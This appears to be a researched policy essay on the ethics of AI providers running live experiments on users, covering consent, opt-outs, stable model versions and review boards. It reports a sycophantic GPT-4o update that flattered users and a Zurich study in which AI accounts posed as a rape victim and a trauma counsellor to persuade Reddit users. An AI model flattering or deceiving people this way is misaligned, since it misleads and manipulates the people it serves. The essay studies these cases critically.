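In January 2023 Rob Morris, co-founder of the mental health service Koko, announced on Twitter that it had used OpenAI's GPT-3 to help support about 4,000 people. Koko connects teenagers and adults who need help with volunteers through messaging apps, and its questions include "What's the darkest thought you have about this?", according to an Ars Technica report reprinted on downes.ca. In the experiment, GPT-3 drafted replies that a volunteer could edit, send or reject. Morris told Gizmodo that 30,000 AI-assisted messages got a very positive response, but Koko stopped after a few days because the replies felt sterile.

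Critics accused Koko of experimenting on vulnerable people without informed consent. Morris blamed a misunderstanding and told Gizmodo that the sign-up process explained the bot and that each message carried a note saying Koko Bot had helped write it. *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns* (2023) reports the further defence that users had consented, but that Koko didn't need their consent because they had accepted the standard user agreement. The claim that Koko didn't need consent is worse, since it would allow the same test with no notice at all.

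Koko was both the care provider and the experimenter, so no third party was there to question the experiment on users' behalf. Koko could read the messages and see their ratings. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes Morris as saying that AI-assisted messages were rated significantly higher, but a rating doesn't show whether someone was safer a week later. Koko also stood to gain a faster service from the same number of volunteers.

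The volunteers could refuse without loss by rejecting a draft and writing their own reply. The people asking for help had less choice. According to Morris, they knew that a bot was involved, but a note attached to a message only lets its reader stop reading, without offering a reply from a person instead. Someone in distress is also unlikely to study a sign-up screen. Koko could have asked "Is it all right if a volunteer uses AI to help write to you?" and sent an ordinary reply to everyone who said no. This would have taken little extra work, since it was already sending ordinary replies.

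Hospitals run randomised tests with much less controversy. NYU Langone Health in New York tests the alerts that its record system shows to doctors, and *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) compares this method to the A/B tests of software companies. *Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes a test of flu vaccination alerts, in which the hospital randomly assigned eligible patients to the existing alert or a reworded one. The new wording made little difference, so the team looked for other faults, such as alerts appearing in places where doctors were carrying out procedures. After these fixes, alerts fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and doctors ordered just as many vaccinations.

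The institution in this case knows almost everything that matters. It can count vaccinations and change the alert the same day if something goes wrong. Both the institution and its doctors benefit from fewer interruptions. The doctors can't opt out of seeing one alert or the other, but the worst likely outcome is a missed reminder, and any patient can still ask for a vaccine or refuse one. Leora Horwitz, a doctor who helped set up NYU's programme, reported with colleagues in 2019 that its routine phone calls to discharged patients made no difference to readmissions. Without random assignment, the staff might have kept making those calls for years.

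But hospitals sometimes have a financial interest in what they test. Mayo Clinic ran a randomised trial of treating acutely ill patients at home, and *Effect of hospital-at-home vs. traditional brick-and-mortar hospital care in acutely ill adults* discloses that Mayo had invested in a company involved in the service. The same paper notes that health systems may hold patents on AI they develop. A hospital with that kind of stake shouldn't be the only body that decides whether its patients may be included in a test.

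It is also unclear who counts as a subject in the NYU tests. Weijer and colleagues don't count patients as research participants merely because their doctor is in a trial of a training course, since the doctor must still do what is best for each patient. By that reasoning, the people whose insurance claims the clerk decides wouldn't be participants either. But the reasoning is weaker for them, because a doctor can usually notice bad advice from a training course, while a clerk can't notice a sentence missing from a summary. The clerk at least needs to know that a test is running and that the full file is worth checking.

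AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's notes, offer a better model of consent. In a trial published in 2025, UCLA Health randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of taking notes. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, so a patient can refuse and still see the same doctor, who takes notes by hand. The patient is agreeing to the recording, not to the experiment, but refusing the recording also keeps the AI out of the appointment. The doctor is usually the person asking, though, and some patients won't want to seem awkward by refusing, which Kipnis would call deferential vulnerability. A receptionist or a form could ask instead.

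### What the contract should require

An institution can't consent for its people, but it can refuse to buy the service until the provider accepts conditions that protect them. Before any test that could affect someone's work, marks or care, the contract should require the provider to:

- tell the institution in writing what will change, for how long, what could go wrong and what data it will collect. The EU's AI Act already requires something similar for the few tests it covers;
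- let the institution refuse without paying more or losing features;
- ask each affected user as well, unless someone independent of the provider has judged that the risk is minimal, and hide the answers from managers and teachers;
- keep the current version available, with the same speed and limits, for anyone who declines;
- tell the institution afterwards which accounts had which version, if the results could affect anyone's pay, marks or treatment, so that it can correct for the difference;
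- return everyone to the old version at once if the institution reports harm.

The fifth condition conflicts with privacy because managers would learn who was in the test. The provider could give the list to a works council, an examinations office or a patient advocate instead. The institution should also promise not to penalise anyone for declining to take part or for mistakes that the test caused.

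A provider that runs thousands of small experiments doesn't need to do all this for each one. The contract can give general permission for tests of things like button colours and loading times, and name the features that the provider may not vary without asking. For the clerk, these would be the length and content of summaries. For a student, they might be how an AI tutor marks work, and for a patient, how the service responds to talk of suicide. The best reason to involve the institution is that it knows better than the provider which features its people rely on.

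Large buyers can probably get such terms. California State University could threaten to cancel, although the low price it got suggests that OpenAI would offer some other customers less. A village school or a four-doctor clinic has to accept the standard contract or go without. Under Weijer and colleagues' distinction, a ministry, a hospital association or a group of school districts can bargain for all its members at once and still leave each student and patient free to say no.

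## What can notice, opt-outs and stable versions achieve?

A village school that has to accept the provider's standard contract can't bargain over experiments, and neither can a freelancer. They have only the choices that the provider gives to every user. Four questions help to judge those choices, and they apply just as well to committees and regulators:

1. Can a user refuse without losing anything?
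2. Does someone independent of the provider judge the risk?
3. Would anyone notice a rare harm and stop the test?
4. Could it work for a company that runs hundreds of tests a month?

Nine measures work by informing users or giving them choices. None does well on all four questions, and hardly any involve an independent judge.

| Measure | Refuse without loss? | Independent judge? | Rare harm noticed and stopped? | Hundreds of tests? |
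|---|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | No | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Notice of each test | Only if users can also decline | No | Somewhat, as users know what to report | Only if each test is small |
| Opt-out | Yes, until the general release | No | No | Yes |
| Opt-in group | Yes | No | Unlikely, as volunteers are few | For some tests |
| Paid volunteers | Yes | Sometimes | Only if researchers stage the harm | No |
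| Telling users afterwards | No | No | Somewhat, but late | Yes |
| Stable version | Yes, while it lasts | No | No | Yes |
| Warning of retirement | No, only a delay | No | No | Yes |
| Export of data and settings | It makes leaving easier | No | No | Yes |

### Notice, before and after

The easiest measure for a provider is a general notice, either announcing that it runs tests or listing its changes. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to try to announce even subtle changes if they could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list 19 changes for October 2026, from a new way to pay in Vietnam to a new main model. They omit the change most likely to matter to a lonely person. On 29 October, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its Free and Go plans. It announced this in a separate set of notes, which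 Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces.

None of the October entries announces an A/B test, either. After a general notice, users still don't know which tests they are in, so the notice doesn't disturb the statistics, but it also doesn't let them refuse a particular test.

Notice of each test is more useful. A clerk who knows that summaries will be shorter for two weeks can check the full file. The number of notices depends on the size of the tests. If a provider runs 300 tests a month and each includes 1% of users, the average user gets three notices a month, which most people could put up with. If each test includes 10% of users, the average user gets 30, or about one a day.

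People soon stop reading frequent messages. Until August 2026, Claude Code normally asked permission before it ran a command, and users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, but in an experiment Anthropic commissioned, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A provider should therefore save its notices for tests that could hurt someone.

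Users do read some messages. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them. This supports ramoz's complaint about the plan-mode test, which shortened one of the few things programmers check.

Notice can also change the behaviour that the provider wants to measure. The provider can keep the comparison fair by sending both groups the same message that they may get either version, which makes them equally alert. But they will be more alert than usual, so a test of short summaries will probably understate the mistakes that clerks would make without notice.

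If advance notice would ruin the test, the provider can tell people afterwards. *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?* (2022) describes a study in which researchers secretly slowed down participants' devices, because anyone thinking about speed would have behaved differently. Their IRB required them to give participants a full explanation at the end. Participants who objected could withdraw silently, and the researchers then discarded their data.

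An AI provider could send each user a monthly message listing the tests their account was in, even if there were hundreds. The message can't undo any harm, but the clerk could reopen the claims decided on shortened summaries, and the family of someone who had a mental health crisis could find out whether the chatbot had been running a test version. If many people withdraw their data, the result may become misleading, because those who fared worst have the most reason to withdraw. The provider should therefore report how many people withdrew from each arm of the test.

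### Opting out

An opt-out is a setting that removes an account from future tests. It is easy for the provider to offer, because the software that picks people for a test can skip those accounts. The comparison stays fair as long as people leave before the software assigns them to a group, though the result then applies only to those who stayed. Few would leave, judging by how many people kept Claude Code's lower default effort after Anthropic told them how to change it. This tendency to keep defaults also makes an opt-out weak protection, since the clerk most at risk may never open the settings page.

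Leaving in the middle of a test is harder to handle. Suppose each arm has 1,000 clerks, of whom 100 handle complicated injury claims. With the old summaries, 10% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900 make a serious mistake during the test, or 19 clerks in all. Shorter summaries double the rate among clerks with complicated claims, so 29 clerks make one. The test ought to detect this increase.

Suppose half of the clerks with complicated claims dislike the short summaries and switch back to the old ones on the first day. Of the 950 who remain, 10 of those with complicated claims and 9 of the others make a serious mistake. The total is 19, the same as in the old-summary arm, so the harm seems to have disappeared. Medical statisticians avoid this error by counting people in the arm they started in, even if they left it. The 50 who switched back would make about 5 mistakes, so the totals would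 be 24 in the short-summary arm and 19 in the other. The provider should also treat the departures as evidence. If 50 people leave one arm and nobody leaves the other, something is wrong with the new version, whatever the other metrics show.

### The safety router

Some changes come with no opt-out, and providers may have a good reason for that. In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a model they hadn't chosen was answering some of their messages. OpenAI was testing a system that sent sensitive messages to a different model. Nick Turley explained the test only after what he called "strong reactions", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

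OpenAI had given a partial warning. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, whichever model the user had picked. Its example was a conversation with signs of acute distress, but the test went well beyond such conversations. The Decoder reported that one user's technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model, as did questions about the chatbot's own persona. Other users confirmed similar results. ChatGPT didn't tell people when it switched models.

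In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted a customer who objected to "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Many of those complaining were paying for the model they had chosen, and they could not turn the router off. Nield compared this to having to watch television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

The safety case is still strong. OpenAI's tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently than its ordinary chat models and are harder to trick. People in a crisis are badly placed to choose a safer model, and those most attached to a chatbot that agrees with them would be the most likely to turn routing off. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update to the default model, made with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory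 responses by 65% to 80%. That figure measures the updated model's answers, not the router, but it shows how much can depend on which model replies to a distressed person.

Many harmless messages were bound to go to the stricter model, because acute distress is rare. If 100 in every 100,000 messages show distress, a detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would also flag about 1,000 harmless messages. More than nine in ten of the messages it reroutes would be harmless. These rates are invented, but any detector of something rare will have this problem. If the stricter model is only a little duller, 95 safer replies may justify a thousand duller ones. People who talk about their feelings every day lose more, because they get the duller model again and again.

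OpenAI could reasonably refuse an opt-out for messages that show acute distress, but it had less excuse for not telling people which model was replying. It could have shown the model's name beside every reply to everyone, since ChatGPT already gave the name to anyone who asked. Unlike a notice that the software had flagged a message, this would not have risked upsetting a distressed person or teaching people to word things differently.

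Outsiders influenced OpenAI's safety work. The company convened an expert council on well-being and AI, and it consults a network of more than 250 physicians. But the council only advises OpenAI, which makes the decisions.

### Volunteers

With an opt-in group, the provider tests a change only on people who have asked to try new versions. OpenAI promised something like this twice after the GPT-4o episode. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentioned more ways for users to test models before release, and a few days later the company announced plans for an opt-in "alpha" phase. OpenAI doesn't seem to have opened such a programme to the public since. The nearest thing is a section headed "alpha models" that appeared briefly in ChatGPT's model menu, described in TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models*. It listed experimental agents that could use a browser.

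OpenAI uses opt-in previews with business customers. In October 2026 it introduced a model for life sciences research to Enterprise accounts through a two-week preview that stayed off until an administrator turned it on. The same month, it gave Pro subscribers a beta feature that predicts their next message to Codex, its programming assistant. That feature was on by default, but subscribers could turn it off.

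The comparison between arms is still fair when all the participants are volunteers, but volunteers differ from other users. People who sign up for unfinished software are probably confident, curious and free to leave, and they may enjoy a change that would badly disrupt a clerk's work.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab shows what a company can learn from consenting volunteers, and how few of them may be dependent on its service. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, with approval from an IRB. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

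They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use, which thumbs-up ratings can't capture. After allowing for how long people talked, those who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but these advantages faded with heavy use. People who talked longer each day were lonelier and more dependent at the end. This doesn't prove that long conversations cause loneliness, because the participants chose how long to talk.

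A company that wants to know whether a warmer voice makes people dependent could run this kind of trial before launching the voice. But the trial's participants averaged only 5.32 minutes of use a day, barely more than the study required, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. After the first week, their average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The trial was also too small to find rare harms. If nobody in a group of n people suffers a harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 981 people. At that rate, a service with 5 million dependent users would harm 15,000 of them.

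Anthropic got round the rarity of dangerous commands by staging them in an experiment. It wanted to change a default in Claude Code so that an automatic check, called auto mode, would approve or block each command instead of asking the user. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

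If one ordinary session in 1,000 contained such a command, an ordinary A/B test would need about a million sessions to include as many. The provider of the clerk's assistant could use the same method without causing any real customer to lose a claim. It could pay experienced clerks to decide invented claims, each with one crucial sentence buried in the file, and count how many they got wrong with each version of the summaries.

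Paid testers in an artificial environment have less to lose than a programmer working on real code, so they may have been more careless. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users had chosen the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also attacked the system, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. Anthropic hired these outsiders to test the risk but made the final decision itself.

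Anthropic announced the new default a week before it took effect in August 2026. Users who had pinned a different setting kept it, and anyone else could switch back with a keystroke. Enterprise accounts temporarily stayed on the old default so that administrators could review the change. Few providers have treated users better when changing an important default, but a months-long study like this is too slow for most tests.

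### Stable versions and retirement

A stable version gives users who refuse an experiment something to fall back on. Companies that build software on a provider's models can already get one through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. They can request an exact dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which remains available until the provider retires it. An employer that built its claims tool this way could compare the old model with its replacement on its own files and choose which week to switch.

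OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days in *Model deprecations*. It also gives an earliest retirement date for each model. For Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027.

People who use ChatGPT itself don't get a fixed version. OpenAI can update a model without changing its name, and the notice it gives before retiring a model varies.

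| Model | Where | Notice | Retirement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ChatGPT | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic API | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 |
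| GPT-4o | OpenAI API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 92 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 183 |

The people who had protested most got the shortest notice, 15 days, while software companies, which have engineers to manage the switch, get months. After the outcry of August 2025, Sam Altman had assured these users of ample notice before any retirement of GPT-4o, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI (2026) argued that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help they wanted, and that very few people still chose GPT-4o. Both claims may be true, but 15 days is too short for someone who needs three weeks to rebuild their prompts.

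API customers can be disappointed too. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 look like generally available models, so OpenAI's three months' notice seems to break its six-month rule, and someone complained on its developer forum of a shutdown "without required notice". Policies that differ between products also confuse people. In *GPT-5.2 disappeared from ChatGPT without advance notice*, a user reported losing the model well before the shutdown date of 10 August 2026 they had found in OpenAI's documents. The date may have applied only to the API, and another user suggested that access depended on the subscription.

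The clerk has even less control. In Enterprise and Edu accounts, an administrator decides whether anyone may use an older model, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Business and education customers could, however, use GPT-4o for another seven weeks after it left ChatGPT, but only inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with users' own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, old conversations and custom GPTs then move automatically to newer models.

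Being able to export conversations helps people who would rather leave, but the copy doesn't include the model they were talking to. They may also have too little time to switch. OpenAI's *Versjonsmerknader*, the Norwegian edition of its release notes, describes a rule from October 2026 for people who must give up a personal ChatGPT workspace because their employer or school has added them to its own. They get seven days to export their chats first, which is enough to download a file but not to move a working routine to another company's assistant. Administrators can't change the period.

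Providers can't keep every model forever. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the cost of serving old models is roughly proportional to their number. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service, partly because many of them loved it. It has not promised to do the same for other models. A provider could control the cost by keeping one stable version at a time and replacing it every six months, with a month's overlap. It shouldn't use the people who choose that version as a control group, because they aren't a random sample.

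### Does a frozen model freeze its faults?

The best argument against stable versions is that they keep people on models with known faults. The model that #Keep4o users wanted back had earlier received an update so agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it. Fortune reported that the model's replacement, GPT-5.2, had additional guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates that look for signs of risk building up over time. People on a frozen model might go without that protection, and those who most want to stay may need it most. Similarly, if Anthropic had promised never to change Claude Code's permission default, its users would still be approving most of the dangerous commands they saw.

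But a stable version also protects people from the new faults that updates bring. Someone on a frozen version of GPT-4o in April 2025 would have avoided the update that made the model flatter its users. Whether people benefit from staying on an old version for a few months therefore depends on whether the next one is safer or worse, which the provider often doesn't know.

A provider can also add protection without replacing the model. It can edit the system prompt, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before it withdrew the GPT-4o update, or route dangerous messages to another model. Offering a stable version would then mean promising not to change the model's weights, manner or features for six months, except for urgent safety fixes. OpenAI's API policy already makes a similar exception by allowing shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. The provider should tell users about each fix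 when it makes it.

How well an exception for safety works depends on how safety is defined. OpenAI's router began with messages showing acute distress and ended up handling ordinary emotional ones. A provider could also describe moving people to a cheaper model as a safety measure. Users can't check such a claim because they don't see the test results, so someone outside the company would have to.

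## Who could review live experiments and stop them?

An outsider checking a provider's claim that a test is safe would have to see the plan, be able to refuse it, and get the results while the test was running. Five kinds of body could do some of this in the users' place. The speeds in the table are estimates.

| Body | What it can do | What it sees | Who pays | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
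| Company's own reviewers | Refuse or change a test, unless a senior manager overrules them | Everything, including live results | The company | Hours to days |
| Board with outside members | Advise, or veto if its charter allows | What the company shows it | The company | Days to weeks |
| Accredited outside board | Withhold approval, which matters only if a law or contract requires it | The written plan and later reports of harm | The company, by fee | Weeks |
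| User representatives | Refuse for a group, or object in public | What users notice and the company discloses | Members, an employer or nobody | Weeks |
| Regulator with a register | Forbid, fine and publish | A short entry for every test, and more on request | Taxpayers | A month or more |

### Reviewers on the payroll

Before the Facebook scandal, the law professor Ryan Calo (2013), in *Consumer Subject Review Boards*, suggested that companies review their own experiments on customers. Calo worried about firms learning when people are weakest, such as when a dieter gives in to junk food, but thought university-style review wouldn't suit businesses that have to work fast and keep trade secrets. Instead, a regulator or the industry would commission a report on principles, and each company studying consumers on a large scale would set up a small committee of its own staff, from fields such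 as law and engineering. The committee would quickly approve experiments clearly meant to benefit customers, but look more closely at a study of how long cinema audiences will sit through advertisements before they demand a refund.

The FTC might reward companies whose boards were strict and open enough by agreeing not to pursue them. Calo admitted that companies would find ways to "pervert and game the system", and offered the idea only as a thought experiment. Calo later claimed a modest benefit. According to Stanford CIS's *Not all creepy*, Calo thought Facebook would have fared better with such a board because it would have had fixed criteria and a record of when and why it approved the emotion study.

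Facebook built a similar process after the scandal, when it announced closer review for research on particular groups, on deeply personal subjects such as emotions, or with academic partners. *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016) describes how the process worked two years later. An employee took each proposal to a research lead, a specialist trained in ethics, who could quickly approve routine tests such as the colour of a button. Proposals about particular groups or deeply personal topics went to five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. Research began only if all five agreed that the benefits were clear and that the company had dealt with the risks. MIT Technology Review reported that a new suicide-prevention tool was the kind of project that needed this review.

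Facebook had a strong rule that any one of its five reviewers could block a study. But the reviewers saw only the proposals that research leads sent them, and leads had to send only those on sensitive topics. Under this process, a research lead could have approved the test of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update without the reviewers, because it wasn't a study of any group or of emotions and its developers thought they had a better chat model.

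In-house reviewers also need their employer to let staff ask awkward questions. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wir durften die entscheidenden Fragen nicht stellen* (2026) is an interview with Anneke Buffone, who worked at Meta for almost seven years and studied compulsive use there. Buffone says that after a whistleblower leaked internal documents in 2021, Meta barred some questions and researchers had to soften findings about safety. Buffone, whom Meta dismissed in 2025, has since testified against the company in court, so this is one side's account. If it is accurate, Meta's reviewers were judging proposals without evidence that its own researchers could have supplied.

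Some OpenAI staff saw the problem with the GPT-4o update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy, but they couldn't block the launch. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a launch. In 2026 it halted the rollout of a new model itself, according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

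But reviewers cannot easily judge an employer that can fire them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight committees that the firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They acknowledge that other accounts are circulating, and the dispute seems to have concerned contacts outside the company, not a product test. Still, a reviewer of product tests needs the same freedom to object. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, also left that August after less than a year (The Irish Times, *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, 2026).

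### Outside members and outside boards

Outside members have less to fear. All eight members of OpenAI's well-being council, who are outsiders, opposed a planned "adult mode" in which ChatGPT would write erotica, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that children would find a way to use it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* adds that OpenAI's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it could misclassify 12 million of some 100 million under-age users a week.

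OpenAI went on developing adult mode. It later postponed the launch more than once, citing other priorities for one of the delays, but said the feature was still coming. The council's unanimous opinion had no formal effect. A veto would have changed that, and the DETOUR bill of 2021 would have required large companies to explain to the FTC how their boards could use one.

A company can also send its plans to an outside board. Drug companies already pay commercial IRBs to review their trials, and accreditation means that another organisation has checked how a board works. But a company may look for a lenient board. In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office sent three commercial boards a plan to test a fictitious surgical gel on patients. Two rejected it and one approved it. An outside board also normally judges a written plan, and afterwards learns only what the company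 reports.

### The Zurich experiment

The best-documented recent failure of review involved a university committee with no commercial interest in the result. On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these debates. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, posted by 33 accounts. For each post, AI models wrote 16 candidate replies and another model chose one. The researchers tailored some replies to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which software had guessed from their old posts.

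In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

An ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules. The researchers told the participants nothing and broke the forum's rule against AI comments. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

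Even binding advice might not have stopped the experiment. The lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before starting it, so the university says the researchers are responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

The researchers also changed their plan. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* reports that the committee had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to using personal profiles without asking again. The committee's procedure made this easy. University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020) lets one opinion cover a group of studies for up to four years. Researchers should return to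 the committee if a change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on an ethics checklist. University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), which the faculty issued after the scandal, still leaves it to the researchers to check whether a change meets that condition.

Nobody stopped the experiment before the researchers finished it. They told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal. The researchers decided not to publish after Reddit threatened legal action and many people protested.

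The bioethicist Samia Hurst disagrees about the risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), she would let a committee waive consent on much the same conditions as the Common Rule and CIOMS, but she thinks an AI posing as a trauma therapist probably carries more than everyday risk.

The researchers could also have studied persuasion with people's consent. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three studies of AI persuasion in which every participant gave informed consent and three bodies approved the work. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned at the end whether a person or an AI had been trying to persuade them. People who know they are in a study may argue differently from people on a forum, but that difference is a weak justification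 for inventing a rape victim.

Hurst also admits that a committee reading the plan might not have foreseen what the AI would pretend to be. This limit applies to every body in the table, so someone needs to watch what happens after approval.

### Representatives and regulators

Hurst thinks the researchers should have asked the moderators first, as one would ask a school before studying its pupils. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand. The moderators know the forum's rules and what would hurt its members, nobody pays them, and they can publicise a bad experiment within hours of learning about it. They are a good model for user representatives, although they see only what users notice or researchers disclose, and nobody elected them.

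Elections could also give seats to users who might resist a safer model. If ChatGPT's users had chosen representatives in August 2025, the people most willing to stand might well have been the #Keep4o protesters. Without elections, only large groups are likely to get their way. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o that month, Sam Altman promised to look at how many people were using it before deciding when to retire it, according to Fortune. That rule puts a small group of very dependent users at a disadvantage. Representatives are therefore more useful on a board alongside doctors and statisticians, much as a prisoners' representative sits on an IRB.

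A regulator can have authority over every company and punish those that ignore it, but it can't read thousands of test plans. A public register would let it act without reading them. For each test, the company would record the change, the number of people affected, the duration, who approved it and the results. The regulator would check an entry when somebody complained. A subscriber whose Claude Code plans had suddenly shrunk could have looked up the reason in the register instead of searching the program file.

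The EU's register for tests of high-risk AI is a start, though it leaves out ordinary product tests. A register also needs someone to check its entries. In the 2009 investigation, the investigators also invented a review board and registered it with the US health department.

### Sorting tests by risk

The Zurich committee meets about every two months. A provider that runs 300 tests a month would have about 600 plans waiting at each meeting. Any review of software experiments therefore has to start with a rule for which plans can go unread.

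| Tier | Example | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Wording of a button | The engineer, who enters the test in the register | Software ends the test if people can no longer do what they came for |
| Limited | Length of answers in a work tool | A trained reviewer outside the product team, within two working days | The institution gets notice, and users can keep the current version |
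| Serious | Warmth toward lonely users | A full board, including outsiders and someone who has relied on a chatbot, within two weeks | Volunteers only. The company measures loneliness and dependence as well as ratings |
| Critical | Behaviour in a crisis | The full board, with clinicians | Simulated conversations come first, and a panel reads every serious case |

The feature alone doesn't settle the tier. The wording of a button is trivial unless the button calls a crisis line. Shorter answers matter little to someone looking up a recipe and a good deal to the clerk who decides claims from them. In the critical tier, the board shouldn't allow any version that clinicians expect to be worse than the present one, however interesting the comparison. Facebook's rule looked at the topic of a study, and a better rule would look at what could happen to the most dependent person likely to be in it.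 A test should go to the full board if any of these is true:

- it changes replies to people who talk about distress, illness or self-harm;
- the company will judge success by return visits, time spent or attachment;
- people whose employer or school requires the tool can't keep the current version;
- returning to the old version wouldn't undo the harm;
- the company knows that children will take part;
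- a member of staff who tried the new version objects in writing;
- the plan changes after approval in a way that makes one of these statements true.

The objection rule would have applied to the GPT-4o update if the testers had written down their doubts. The last condition comes from Zurich's checklist, but someone other than the experimenter has to apply it.

Companies will be tempted to put tests in too low a tier. An outside board can discourage this by rechecking a random sample. Suppose 270 of the 300 monthly tests are in the trivial tier and ten of those don't belong there. If the board checks 30 of the 270 short entries, a day's work for one person, it has about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the company misplaces ten tests every month and the board keeps checking 30, the chance of finding at least one within three months is about 97%.

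### Watching a test while it runs

Large medical trials often have a data monitoring board of doctors and statisticians who have no stake in the result. The doctors treating the patients usually don't know who is getting the drug, but the board can find out. At fixed points during the trial, the board compares the groups' results and recommends whether to continue, change or stop.

An American trial of heart drugs shows why this matters for AI companies. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, reasonably assuming that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. By 1989, 56 of the 730 patients in the trial taking either of two of these drugs had died, against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators followed their monitoring board's advice and stopped giving both drugs before the trial's planned end. The drugs had done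 well on the measure doctors were using, as the GPT-4o update did on thumbs-up ratings.

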